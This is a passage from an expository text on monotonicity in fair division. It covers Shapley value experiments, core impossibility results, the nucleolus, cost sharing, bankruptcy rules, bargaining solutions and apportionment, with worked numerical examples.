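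A mixture of the Shapley value and equal division accounts for at least 97.8 per cent of the variation in average choices in each version. The estimated weight on the Shapley value was 0.368 with the quiz, 0.369 without it and 0.613 for the musicians. In the first two versions, a recipient whose Shapley value was $10 above an equal share therefore got about $3.70 more than an equal share. Whether recipients had earned their objects made almost no difference, perhaps because decision makers did not know how hard the quiz was. In the example with fees of $800, $600 and $400, the musicians received $374, $296 and $231 on average, compared with Shapley values of $400, $300 and $200.

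The average allocations satisfied symmetry and desirability, and largely satisfied additivity, but they clearly violated the requirement that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. In one game, recipients 1 and 2 could earn the full $60 without recipient 3, who still received $11.34 on average with the quiz and $13.00 without it. Only 27 to 35 per cent of decision makers, depending on the version, followed the requirement.

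de Clippel and Rozen also report support for monotonicity, by which they mean a strict form of the coalitional axiom: every member of a group must receive more when the group's worth rises. This test is not demanding, since the total also rose in each of their comparisons and equal division would have passed. Among decision makers who did not simply split equally in both games, between 69 and 76 per cent gave everyone more when only the total rose.

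Their data allow a harder test. In four of the games, recipient 1 could earn $40 with either of the others, so only its contribution to the pair of them varied. The table shows recipient 1's average share, with the musicians' amounts divided by ten:

| Worth of recipients 2 and 3 | Total | Recipient 1's contribution to that pair | Shapley value | With quiz | Without quiz | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
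| $40 | $60 | $20 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| $20 | $50 | $30 | $23.33 | $19.07 | $19.64 | $22.23 |
| $0 | $40 | $40 | $26.67 | $17.70 | $18.33 | $21.69 |
| $0 | $70 | $70 | $36.67 | $27.71 | $28.81 | $33.06 |

Strong monotonicity requires that no column fall from one row to the next. But in the first two versions, recipient 1's average share fell as its contribution rose from $20 to $40, because the total fell from $60 to $40. For the musicians, the only fall is smaller than the sampling error. Weak monotonicity allows these falls and requires only that the last row have the largest share, which it does in all three versions.

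The mixture may have fit well because no recipient could earn anything alone. d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, dropped this restriction in two online experiments with 75 and 74 participants, who divided gold among three characters in a video game. Participants gave much more weight to what each character could earn alone than the Shapley value does. In one set of games, two characters had equal Shapley values but one could earn more alone, and most of the unequal divisions favoured that character. Even rules with a separate multiplier for each group size matched only about 40 per cent of participants to within 10 of the 60 gold pieces, and many of these participants had split the gold equally every time.

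Participants' divisions satisfied the weaker axioms more often. Between 89 and 96 per cent respected desirability, which d'Eon and Larson call local monotonicity. They could test coalitional monotonicity in only two pairs of games, where 97 and 77 per cent of participants complied. These figures overstate how many people deliberately rewarded larger contributions, because equal division satisfies both axioms and at least a third of participants in the first experiment chose it in each game. Strong monotonicity had less support, since only 11 per cent of divisions gave nothing to a character who contributed nothing.

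## Can a monotonic rule also give no group a reason to leave?

A division is stable if no group could do better by leaving. With four or more players, any rule that always chooses a stable division must sometimes violate coalitional monotonicity. The two requirements are compatible for three players and in some special classes of larger games.

### Stable divisions

Under the Shapley value, the three musicians get $400, $300 and $200. Musicians 1 and 2 get $700 together but could earn $800 as a duo, so they would do better without musician 3. The core is the set of divisions that give no group such a reason to leave. A division is in the core if the shares add up to v(N) and every group S receives a total of at least v(S).

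The musicians' core contains only one division. Each musician belongs to two of the three duos, so the amounts the duos receive add up to twice the total, or $1,800. The duos could earn $800, $600 and $400 on their own, which also adds up to $1,800, so each must receive exactly what it could earn. The shares are therefore $500, $300 and $100. If musicians 2 and 3 could earn $500 as a duo, the duos would need $1,900 and the core would be empty.

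When participants share a cost, the core requires that no group pay more than it would pay to supply itself. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982) point out in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* that this is equivalent to charging every group at least the extra cost of including it. The first version matters because a group that pays too much may withdraw. The second is a reason to want a core division even when nobody can withdraw, since other participants subsidise any group that pays less than its extra cost.

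### Young's impossibility theorem

Young's 1985 example has five players. In the table, every group not listed earns 0.

| Group | Worth before | Worth after |
|---|---|---|
| {3, 5} | 3 | 3 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 3 |
| {1, 3, 4} | 9 | 9 |
| {2, 4, 5} | 9 | 9 |
| {1, 2, 4, 5} | 9 | 12 |
| all five players | 11 | 12 |

Each player belongs to three of the first five groups, so the amounts these groups receive add up to three times the total. Before the change this is 33, which is also the sum of the five groups' worths, so each group must receive exactly its worth. Since {1,2,4,5} receives 9, player 3 gets 2, which leaves 1 for player 5 from the worth of {3,5}. Since {1,2,3} receives 3, players 4 and 5 get 8 between them, so player 4 gets 7. The worths of the remaining two groups then imply that player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 1.

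After the change, the five groups could earn a combined 36, which is again three times the total, and the same steps determine every share. The only division in the core changes from (0, 1, 2, 7, 1) to (3, 0, 0, 6, 3). Players 2 and 4 belong to both groups whose worth rose, yet each loses 1.

Players 2 and 4 lose because the other four players can now earn the whole 12 without player 3. Player 3 therefore gets nothing, and player 5 must receive at least 3 to keep {3,5} from leaving. The group {1,2,3} needs 3, which leaves at most 9 for players 4 and 5, and so at most 6 for player 4. The group {1,3,4} needs 9, which leaves at most 3 for players 2 and 5, and so nothing for player 2.

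Coalitional monotonicity covers a rise in one group's worth at a time, so we have to make the change in two steps, first raising the worth of the full five-player group. The core of the resulting game contains (3, 0, 0, 6, 3), so it is not empty. Under a coalitionally monotonic rule, neither player 2 nor player 4 can lose at either step, so the rule cannot choose from the core in all three games. Adding players who contribute nothing extends the result to larger games, because such players get 0 in every core division.

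### Four players are enough

Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, proved that the conflict already arises with four players. Izquierdo and Rafels, in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, give a short proof using a family of markets. In the simplest market, two people have a left glove each and two have a right glove each. A pair is worth $1, so any three people can earn $1 and all four can earn $2.

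Suppose a coalitionally monotonic rule always chooses from the core, and the three owners other than the first left-glove owner become able to earn $2 together. These three must receive the whole $2, so the first left-glove owner gets nothing. Each right-glove owner could still earn $1 with that person, so each must receive $1. This leaves nothing for the second left-glove owner. Because the second left-glove owner belongs to the group that improved, monotonicity implies that this owner also received nothing before the change. The same argument with each of the other groups of three shows that every owner originally received nothing, which is impossible because they had $2 to share.

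Izquierdo and Rafels allow the rule to select several divisions at once. Their version of monotonicity requires only that, for each division selected before the change, some division selected afterwards leaves no member of the improved group worse off. Even so, no rule that always selects from the core can satisfy it. The game theorist Michael Maschler had warned that anyone who wants a unique outcome in the core must accept some violations of monotonicity, and this result shows that violations are unavoidable even when the rule can select several outcomes. The same impossibility holds for the bargaining set, which contains the core and also allows divisions where a player can answer every objection from another player.

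For three players, Housman and Clark found infinitely many coalitionally monotonic rules that choose from the core whenever it is not empty. In one such rule, each player starts with the amount it adds by joining the other two. We then reduce all three amounts equally until they add up to the total, but never take a player below what it could earn alone. If a duo's worth rises, only the third player's starting amount falls, so the reduction for the duo's members shrinks or stays the same. If the musicians' total rises from $900 to $960, their starting amounts rise by $60 each to $560, $360 and $160. Reducing each by $40 leaves them with $520, $320 and $120, so each gains $20.

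### The nucleolus

The core is compatible with aggregate monotonicity. If only the total rises, we can start from any core division, share the increase equally, and stay in the core. But a rule that chooses from the core can still violate the axiom.

The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, is the best-known example. A group's excess is its worth minus its members' total shares, which is the amount it would gain by leaving. The nucleolus makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. It always produces a single division, which is in the core if the core is not empty.

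In 1974 Nimrod Megiddo found a nine-player game in which a rise in the total makes the nucleolus give a player less. Toru Hokari later proved, as Izquierdo and Rafels report, that this can happen with only four players, even in convex games, where joining a larger group never reduces a player's contribution. *Monotonic core solutions* (Arin, 2010) cites a similar result for games in which one player has a veto. The per capita nucleolus, which divides each group's excess by its number of members before comparing excesses, avoids this problem. It satisfies aggregate monotonicity and still chooses from the core.

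### Sharing the cost of water in Sweden

Young and colleagues compared several rules using a water supply system for 18 municipalities in Skåne, southern Sweden. They combined the municipalities into six units and estimated the lowest cost of supplying each group of units. Six separate systems would have cost 108.61 million kronor, and a joint system 83.82 million. They then calculated how each rule would divide the bill if the joint system cost 4 million more and the alternatives cost the same as before.

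The table shows the change in each unit's bill, in millions of kronor. The columns give the main town or towns in each unit.

| Rule | Original bills in the core? | Ängelholm | Helsingborg | Kävlinge and Lomma | Lund | Malmö | Trelleborg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | yes | +0.41 | +1.19 | −0.49 | +1.19 | +0.84 | +0.84 |
| Separable costs | no | +1.88 | +0.91 | −0.16 | +0.07 | +0.65 | +0.65 |
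| Shapley value | no | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| Per capita nucleolus | yes | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| Proportional nucleolus | yes | +0.25 | +0.74 | +1.20 | +1.17 | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| Population | no | +0.48 | +1.00 | +0.16 | +0.40 | +1.64 | +0.33 |

Under the nucleolus, the bill for Kävlinge and Lomma falls from 5.00 to 4.51 million because the project has become more expensive. Their bill also falls under the separable costs–remaining benefits method, which American planners used for multipurpose reservoirs. This method first charges each unit the extra cost of including it, then divides the remaining cost in proportion to what each unit still saves. A 4 million overrun raises each of the six extra costs by 4 million, so the first part of the bills rises by 24 million in total and the second part falls by 20 million. For Kävlinge and Lomma,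 the second part falls by slightly more than the 4 million rise in the first.

The Shapley value divides the overrun equally, but its original bills are not stable. The Helsingborg, Kävlinge–Lomma and Lund units would together pay 27.69 million, although they could supply themselves for 27.26 million.

The study's cost figures imply that the core is empty after the overrun, so the lower bill for Kävlinge and Lomma does not secure a stable division. The extra costs of including the same three units are then 13.85, 4.82 and 10.40 million. A core division would have to charge them at least the sum, 29.07 million, which is more than the 27.26 million they would pay on their own. Young and colleagues consider monotonicity important here because participants usually agree on a rule before construction and then give up their alternatives, so the rule also has to divide any later overrun.

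Young and colleagues favour the proportional nucleolus, which measures each group's excess relative to the savings it could make alone. It divides an overrun in proportion to what each unit saves by taking part, which seems fairer than equal shares when some units benefit much more than others. The region had chosen to divide costs by population. In the study's example, this would charge the Malmö unit 34.22 million, although supplying itself would cost 20.81 million. They do not find the region's choice surprising, since population figures are harder to dispute than forecasts of costs and demand.

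### Convex games

The conflict disappears in convex games, where Shapley proved that the Shapley value is in the core. Suppose all the players arrive in some order and each receives what it adds to the worth of those already there. Each member of a group S joins the members of S who came before it, and perhaps some outsiders. In a convex game, its contribution is therefore at least as large as it would be if only the members of S arrived. The contributions without outsiders add up to v(S), so S receives at least its worth. This is true for every order, so it is also true for the average over all orders, which is the Shapley value.

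Other core rules can violate monotonicity in convex games. Arin gives a six-player example in which no group can earn anything without player 1. Player 1 and any four others can earn 4, and all six can earn 10. Then the amount players 1 to 5 can earn together rises to 8, and the amount all six can earn rises to 12. Player 1 belongs to both groups that improved, but its payoff under the per capita nucleolus falls from 5 to about 4.1, while its Shapley value rises from 2.33 to 2.80. This loss is not necessary for stability, because the new core includes a division that gives player 1 all 12.

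Using the Shapley value in convex games and some other core rule elsewhere violates even aggregate monotonicity. In another of Arin's examples, player 1 and any two of the three other players can earn 4, and all four players can also earn only 4. Any one of the other three is unnecessary, so the only core division gives player 1 all 4. If all four can instead earn 8, the game becomes convex and player 1's Shapley value is only 3.

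Arin proposes excusing a core rule's violations of monotonicity only when staying in the core makes them unavoidable. Neither version of the nucleolus meets this standard, and Arin leaves open whether any rule meets it in all games with a non-empty core.

Izquierdo and Rafels study joint production in which output per unit of input never falls as the group uses more input. Whatever core division the group starts from, if one player contributes more input, the new core includes a division that gives this player more than before. The result fails if two players contribute more at once. Suppose three players have 1, 2 and 3 units of input, and each unit produces 1 if a group has fewer than 5 units and 1.5 otherwise. The total is 9, and (1, 5, 3) is in the core. If players 1 and 2 each add a unit, the total rises to 12, but players 1 and 3 now have 5 units between them and can produce 7.5 without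 player 2. Player 2 can therefore get at most 4.5, which is less than the 5 it got before.

### When new members join

Sprumont (1990), in *Population monotonic allocation schemes for cooperative games with transferable utility*, defines a population-monotonic scheme as one that specifies a division for every group that might form and never lowers a member's share when others join. Every division in such a scheme is in the core of its group. If a smaller group left, its members would have only its worth to share, and the scheme already gives them at least that much in the larger group.

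In a convex game, applying the Shapley value to each group gives such a scheme. If a newcomer takes a random place in the order of arrival, each existing member joins either the same players as before or those players and the newcomer, so its contribution cannot fall. *Population-Monotonicity of the Nucleolus on a Class of Public Good Problems* (Sonmez, 2014) shows that the nucleolus is not population monotonic, even in convex games.

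The market with four gloves has no population-monotonic scheme, although its core is not empty. If one left-glove owner deals with two right-glove owners, only one of the two is needed to make a pair, so the core gives the left-glove owner the whole dollar. Each of the four owners gets $1 in the same way in the group of three where that person has the only glove of one kind. A population-monotonic scheme would have to give each of them at least $1 when all four trade, which takes $4, but there is only $2. *Population Lorenz-monotonic allocation schemes for TU-games* (Izquierdo Aznar, Montes and Rafels, 2024) reports Sprumont's general result that no market has such a scheme if it has at least two buyers and two sellers and each buyer could trade profitably with each seller.

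When users share the cost of the cheapest network that connects them all to a source, a population monotonic allocation scheme always exists. *Minimum cost spanning tree games and population monotonic allocation schemes* (2004) gives an algorithm that finds one.

### Risk pools that can grow

Insurers, companies and governments pool risks to reduce the total cost of bearing them, and may later want to admit new members. Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools*, treat the saving from pooling as the group's worth. They prove that every group has a nonempty core if every member values risk in a way that rewards diversification. Nonempty cores do not guarantee a population-monotonic scheme, as the glove market shows.

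They study two rules that members can write into a contract when they form a pool, without knowing who might join later:

- The proportional-cost rule gives each member a fixed weight and divides the pool's cost in proportion to the weights. It is population-monotonic exactly when the pool's cost per unit of weight never rises as members join.
- The pricing rule charges members for the risks they bring, at the prices that would prevail if the pool were a market of its own. Its division is always in the core, but a newcomer can change the prices to a member's disadvantage.

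We can apply both rules to two small insurers and a riskier one. Each insurer values a loss at its expected amount plus its variance. All three expect to lose 10, and their losses are independent, with a variance of 6 for each small insurer and 54 for the risky one. Alone, their costs are 16, 16 and 64. Any pool minimizes its total cost by splitting all losses equally, and its members can then also make cash payments to one another. With equal weights, the proportional-cost rule requires no payments.

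| Pool | Equal weights: each member's cost | Pricing: each small insurer's cost | Pricing: risky insurer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small insurers | 13 | 13 | – |
| Two small insurers and the risky one | 17.33 | 6.67 | 38.67 |
| One small insurer and the risky one | 25 | 1 | 49 |

If the risky insurer joins the two small ones, equal weights raise each small insurer's cost from 13 to 17.33. The pricing rule lowers it to 6.67, because the newcomer pays the others to take on part of its risk. But suppose one small insurer starts a pool with the risky one. When the other small insurer joins, the pricing rule raises the first small insurer's cost from 1 to 6.67, because more insurers compete to bear the risk.

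Blier-Wong and Lauzier identify conditions under which each rule protects existing members. For example, the pricing rule does so for a standard class of risk measures if all members' losses rise and fall together. For the three insurers, the proportional-cost rule gives a population-monotonic scheme if each insurer's weight is the cost it would bear alone, but equal weights and the pricing rule do not. Under the proportional-cost rule, each small insurer pays 13 with the other small one, 10 with the risky one and 8.67 with both, while the risky insurer pays 40 with one partner and 34.67 with two. Members can agree on these weights without knowing who might join, but the weights do not protect them from every newcomer. If an insurer certain to lose 100 joined the two small ones, each small insurer's cost would rise from 13 to about 15.

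## How should shares respond to larger claims or better options?

When a company goes bankrupt, a court divides what is left among its creditors according to how much the company owes each of them. The creditors cannot earn anything by forming groups. A claims problem consists of an estate and a list of claims that add up to at least as much as the estate. A rule must pay out the whole estate and give each claimant between zero and their full claim. The economist Barry O'Neill introduced this model in 1982, and *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys the large literature that followed.

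### Four rules for a bankrupt estate

In each formula below, λ is a number chosen so that the awards add up to the estate.

| Rule | Award on a claim of c |
|---|---|
| Proportional | λ × c |
| Constrained equal awards | c or λ, whichever is smaller |
| Constrained equal losses | c − λ, but never less than 0 |
| Talmud, if the estate is at most half the total claims | c/2 or λ, whichever is smaller |
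| Talmud, if the estate is larger | c/2 or c − λ, whichever is larger |

Suppose three people claim 100, 200 and 300 from an estate of 200. The next table shows what each receives, and how that changes if the first person claims 150 instead or if the estate is 400.

| Rule | Estate of 200 | First claim rises to 150 | Estate rises to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33.3, 66.7, 100 | 46.2, 61.5, 92.3 | 66.7, 133.3, 200 |
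| Equal awards | 66.7, 66.7, 66.7 | 66.7, 66.7, 66.7 | 100, 150, 150 |
| Equal losses | 0, 50, 150 | 0, 50, 150 | 33.3, 133.3, 233.3 |
| Talmud | 50, 75, 75 | 66.7, 66.7, 66.7 | 50, 125, 225 |

The awards of 50, 75 and 75 come from a Talmudic case about a man whose estate was too small to pay what he owed his three widows. They puzzled scholars for nearly two thousand years, until Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler explained them in 1985 using another Talmudic case, in which two people claim the same garment. Each person concedes whatever they do not claim, and they split the rest equally. The first two widows receive 125 between them. The first claims only 100 of this, so she concedes 25 to the second. They split the remaining 100 equally, which gives them 50 and 75. The same method gives the awards for every other pair.

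### Why all four rules are monotonic

Three axioms apply to claims problems:

- Order preservation: in any one problem, a larger claim does not receive less than a smaller one.
- Claims monotonicity: if one person's claim rises and nothing else changes, that person does not receive less.
- Resource monotonicity: if the estate grows, nobody receives less.

The first is the local axiom, and many authors add that a claimant with a larger claim must lose at least as much as one with a smaller claim. The other two axioms compare different problems.

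One argument shows that all four rules satisfy all three axioms. Each rule works like a dial that starts with nobody receiving anything and ends with everyone receiving their full claim. Turning it up raises the percentage of each claim that the court pays under the proportional rule, raises a ceiling on awards under equal awards, and lowers the common loss under equal losses. Under the Talmud rule, it raises a ceiling until everyone has half their claim, then lowers the common loss. Turning the dial up never reduces an award, and at any setting a larger claim receives at least as much as a smaller one, which is order preservation. A larger estate means turning the dial up, so nobody loses. If one claim rises and the dial stays where it is, the total payout cannot fall, so keeping within the estate may require turning the dial down but never up. The other claimants therefore do not gain,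 and since the estate is fixed, the claimant whose claim rose does not lose.

Other rules satisfy the axioms too. O'Neill's random arrival rule pays claimants in full, in random order, until the money runs out, then averages the payments over all orders. For the estate of 200 it gives 33.3, 83.3 and 83.3. The rule is the Shapley value of a game in which a group's worth is whatever remains after everyone else receives their full claim. The nucleolus of the same game is the Talmud rule, so nobody loses under the nucleolus when there is more to divide, although this can happen in some other games.

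Thomson remarks that monotonicity axioms are "easily met" in this model, unlike in many others. They still exclude some rules:

- Divide proportionally if the claims total at most 600, and use equal awards otherwise. With an estate of 200, the third person receives 100 by claiming 300 but only 66.7 by claiming 301. This violates claims monotonicity.
- Use equal awards for estates of up to 200 and equal losses for larger ones. When the estate grows from 200 to 201, the first person's award falls from 66.7 to 0. This violates resource monotonicity.
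- Pay the claimants in a fixed order until the money runs out. An estate of 100 then goes entirely to the first person, who has the smallest claim. This violates order preservation.

Each of these rules violates only one of the three axioms, so none of the axioms follows from the other two.

Turnovec's proof that global monotonicity implies local monotonicity has a close counterpart here. Suppose two people have equal claims and receive equal awards, and then one of the claims rises. By claims monotonicity, that person's award does not fall. If the other person's award does not rise, the person with the larger claim receives at least as much as the other. With two claimants, claims monotonicity guarantees that the other person's award does not rise. With three or more, the other person could gain at a third person's expense, so a separate axiom is needed to rule this out. Thomson calls it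 others-oriented claims monotonicity, and all four rules satisfy it.

Claimants can also differ in their past losses. *Historical claims problems* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) studies groups that face repeated shortages, such as water users in a series of droughts. Its method adds each person's past losses to their current claim, applies a standard rule, and adjusts the result so that nobody gets more than their current claim. Suppose two people claim 100 and 120 from an estate of 110, and the first went 80 short last year. The proportional rule then uses claims of 180 and 120, and awards 66 and 44. The first person receives more despite having the smaller current claim, but only because of the earlier loss. All four rules still satisfy claims monotonicity after this change.

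### Which axioms choose among the rules?

Other axioms do separate the four rules.

| Axiom | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gains by splitting a claim among several names | yes | no | yes | no |
| Nobody gains by merging claims | yes | yes | no | no |
| Self-duality: the rule divides a shortfall as it would divide an estate of that size | yes | no | no | yes |
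| Composition up: the rule can divide money that arrives later separately, by the remaining claims | yes | yes | yes | no |
| With n claimants, each gets at least 1/n of their claim, or 1/n of the estate if the claim is larger than the estate | no | yes | no | yes |

With an estate of 200, the person who claims 300 gets 66.7 under equal awards, but would get 120 by splitting the claim into three claims of 100. Under equal losses, the first two people get 50 between them, but would get 100 if they merged their claims. O'Neill proved that only the proportional rule prevents people from gaining by either splitting or merging claims, given symmetry, continuity and a few other basic conditions.

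The earlier table illustrates self-duality. Under the Talmud rule, an estate of 400 leaves the claimants short by 50, 75 and 75, which are also their awards from an estate of 200. Juan Moreno-Ternero and Antonio Villar showed that the Talmud rule is the only one that satisfies self-duality, the lower bound in the last row, and consistency. All four rules are consistent, meaning that if some claimants take their awards and leave, applying the rule again to the remaining claimants does not change their awards.

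Claims monotonicity can help to choose a rule when combined with another axiom. One such axiom requires a claim to be paid in full whenever the estate could cover everyone after all larger claims were cut to that claim's size. For two people, equal awards is the only rule that satisfies both axioms, a result that Thomson credits to Chun-Hsien Yeh. A person who claims at most half the estate gets the whole claim. If both claim more than half and one gets less than half, that person would have done better by claiming exactly half, which violates claims monotonicity. So each gets half. Adding consistency extends the result to any number of claimants.

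A rule can also combine equal and proportional division. In *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems*, Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues (2026) describe rules that give every claimant a fixed minimum, or their whole claim if it is smaller, and divide the rest in proportion to the remaining claims. They suggest using such a rule to divide the world's remaining carbon budget among countries. With a minimum of 50, the claimants to the estate of 200 receive 55.6, 66.7 and 77.8. The dial argument also applies to these rules, so all three monotonicity axioms hold for every minimum.

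The paper also states that these rules satisfy composition up, but its own example is a counterexample. With claims of 50 and 100, an estate of 100 and a minimum of 25, the awards are 37.5 and 62.5. If the estate is instead divided in two installments of 50, the minimum applies twice and each claimant gets 50.

### A reason to exaggerate

Under a claims-monotonic rule, people never lose by claiming more, and often gain. If claims are free and everyone faces the same upper limit, the choice among standard rules may not matter. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) cites a 2012 result by Itai Ashlagi and others that, in this case, every pure-strategy equilibrium gives equal awards, up to that limit.

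Zumer and colleagues study courts that make claims costly, with each dollar of a false claim costing at least as much as a dollar of a true one. People report honestly if claiming a true dollar never costs more than it brings in and claiming a false dollar always costs at least what it brings in. Under the proportional rule, an extra dollar of claim can bring in anything from almost nothing to almost a dollar, depending on the other claims. Honesty is therefore guaranteed only if true claims cost nothing to prove and false ones cost at least a dollar for each dollar claimed.

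The contested garment rule works much better for two people. As long as no claim exceeds the estate, an extra dollar of claim brings in exactly 50 cents. The rule therefore works if claiming an extra dollar costs at most 50 cents when the claim is true and at least 50 cents when it is false. Zumer and colleagues prove that no other piecewise smooth rule for two people allows so wide a range of costs. So a court that uses the proportional rule, the most common one in practice, has the least room for error when it decides how much proof to demand.

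### Bargaining over a set of options

Two claimants might also settle by negotiation. In a two-person bargaining problem, the players can agree on any pair of payoffs in a given set, and each gets a known payoff if they don't agree. Payoffs measure how much each player values an outcome, so one player can't necessarily transfer them to the other. The players can use lotteries, which makes the set convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

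The Nash solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the players' gains over their no-deal payoffs. A weighted version covers players with unequal entitlements. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of their ideal gains and makes that fraction as large as possible. A player's ideal gain is the most that player could gain without leaving the other worse off than with no deal.

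If two people claim 100 and 200 from an estate of 200, and value only money, the Nash solution gives them 100 each, the same as the equal awards rule. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 66.7 and 133.3, the same as the proportional rule. Each solution matches the same rule whenever there are two claimants and neither claim exceeds the estate, so both solutions are monotonic in those cases. For other sets of options, they can behave differently.

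Individual monotonicity requires that a player not receive less when their options improve. For player 2, this means that player 1's ideal payoff stays the same and, for every payoff player 1 might get, the most player 2 could get at the same time rises or stays the same. The same applies with the players' roles reversed.

The Nash solution violates this axiom. Let the no-deal payoffs be zero, and let the first set of options have corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (3/4, 3/4). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each player 3/4. Now let the corners be (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0.7). This set contains the first one and allows player 2 to get more. For instance, if player 1 gets 3/4, player 2 can now get up to 0.775 instead of 0.75. But the product of gains is now largest at (1, 0.7), so the Nash solution reduces player 2's payoff from 0.75 to 0.7. Both ideal payoffs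 are still 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

This is a weaker objection than a violation of global monotonicity in voting, where only one player gains weight. Here, any new agreement that is better for player 2 at a given payoff for player 1 also improves player 1's options. In the new set, player 2 gives up only 0.3 for each unit player 1 gains, and the Nash solution gives player 1 more because of this favourable rate. Player 2 can reasonably complain about getting less from a better set of options, but player 1 can reply that the improvement mostly favoured player 1.

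The condition on player 1's ideal payoff also matters. Suppose the players can get any pair of payoffs between 0 and 1, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give them 1 each. If (2, 0) and all its mixtures with the old options become possible, player 2's options are no worse at any payoff for player 1. But player 1's ideal payoff rises to 2, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (4/3, 2/3) and player 2 loses a third of its payoff. The Nash solution stays at (1, 1).

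### What the 1975 theorem gives up

Nash proved that his solution is the only one with four properties:

- Pareto optimality: no other agreement is better for one player and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: if the players' positions are interchangeable, they get equal payoffs.
- Scale independence: changing the zero point or unit of a player's payoffs does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the players would not have chosen does not change the agreement.

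Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the last property with individual monotonicity and proved that only their solution satisfies every property on the new list.

The proof is short if players can always accept less than they could get. By scale independence, we can set the no-deal payoffs to 0 and the ideal payoffs to 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is then some point (k, k). The set with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (k, k) is symmetric, so any solution with the first three properties must choose (k, k) from it. The full set contains this set and has the same ideal payoffs, so by individual monotonicity neither player gets less than k in the full set. No agreement in the full set gives one player more than k without giving the other less, so the solution is (k, k).

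The tradeoff is that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can depend on options that are not chosen. If two players can divide one unit of payoff in any way, both this solution and the Nash solution give each player 1/2. If player 2 can no longer get more than 1/2, equal division is still possible, but player 2's ideal payoff has halved. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (2/3, 1/3), while the Nash solution does not change. Whether this is a fault depends on whether a player's best possible payoff should count in negotiations even when nobody expected to agree on it.

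### More than two players

Nash's theorem extends to any number of players, but the 1975 theorem does not. In *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, Roth (1979) proved that with three or more players, no solution combines Pareto optimality and symmetry with even a weaker form of monotonicity, which requires that nobody lose when the set of options grows and the ideal payoffs stay the same.

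For three players, suppose the options are (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and their mixtures. In every Pareto-optimal agreement, player 3 gets 1. Now suppose the options grow to include all payoffs between 0 and 1 that add up to at most 2. The players are now interchangeable, so each must get 2/3. Player 3 loses 1/3, even though every player's ideal payoff is still 1.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays monotonic in this sense but is no longer Pareto optimal. In the first set, the only agreement that gives everyone the same fraction of their ideal gain is (0, 0, 0). If players can also accept less than they could get, the solution is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), although player 3 could have 1 without reducing the others' gains. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, extends the solution by making the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest,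 and so on. This restores Pareto optimality, giving (1/2, 1/2, 1) here, but Imai has to limit individual monotonicity to certain comparable sets of options.

The egalitarian solution in Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977) avoids the problem by giving every player the same gain and making it as large as possible. Nobody can lose when the set of options grows, because the old agreement is still available and the new equal gain is therefore at least as large. This holds for any number of players, however their ideal payoffs change. In the example where (2, 0) becomes possible, the solution stays at (1, 1).

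The table compares the three solutions for two players who can always accept less than they could get.

| Property | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | yes | yes | only in a weak form |
| Scale independence | yes | yes | no |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | no | yes |
| Individual monotonicity | no | yes | yes |
| Nobody loses when the set of options grows in any way | no | no | yes |

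The weak form of Pareto optimality excludes only agreements that both players could improve on at once. If player 1 can get at most 1 and player 2 can get up to 2 at the same time, the egalitarian solution is (1, 1), even though player 2 could get 2 without leaving player 1 with less.

Losing scale independence is more serious. If two people divide one unit of payoff, each gets 1/2. Doubling the numbers that represent player 2's payoffs changes nothing real, but equalizing the gains then gives player 2 only 1/3 in the original units. The solution therefore makes sense only if we can compare how much different people gain. In money disputes, the parties may accept dollars as a common measure, but for other outcomes there may be no obvious unit.

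The same trade-off arises when groups as well as individuals have options. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extend the egalitarian solution to games in which players cannot freely transfer payoffs. They prove that, given some other weak axioms, egalitarian solutions are the only monotonic ones. When players can transfer payoffs freely, these solutions become the weighted Shapley values.

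## Can seats be divided monotonically among states or parties?

Apportionment is the problem of dividing a fixed number of seats among states in proportion to population, or among parties in proportion to votes. A state's exact share is the number of seats multiplied by its fraction of the population. Gölz, Peters and Procaccia (2022), in *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins*, calculate that New York's exact share of the 435 seats in the US House of Representatives was 26.56 after the 2020 census. Seats, unlike money, cannot be split, so an apportionment method must convert such shares into whole numbers.

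Four axioms are central:

- Order preservation: a larger state does not get fewer seats than a smaller one.
- Quota: each state gets its exact share, rounded up or down. This has nothing to do with the quota in a voting rule.
- House monotonicity: if the number of seats rises and populations stay the same, no state loses a seat.
- Population monotonicity: a state that grows relative to another does not lose a seat while the other gains one.

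Order preservation is the local axiom, as it was for claims. House monotonicity, the seat version of resource monotonicity, is global. Population monotonicity is also global, but it concerns how the seats of two states change from one problem to another.

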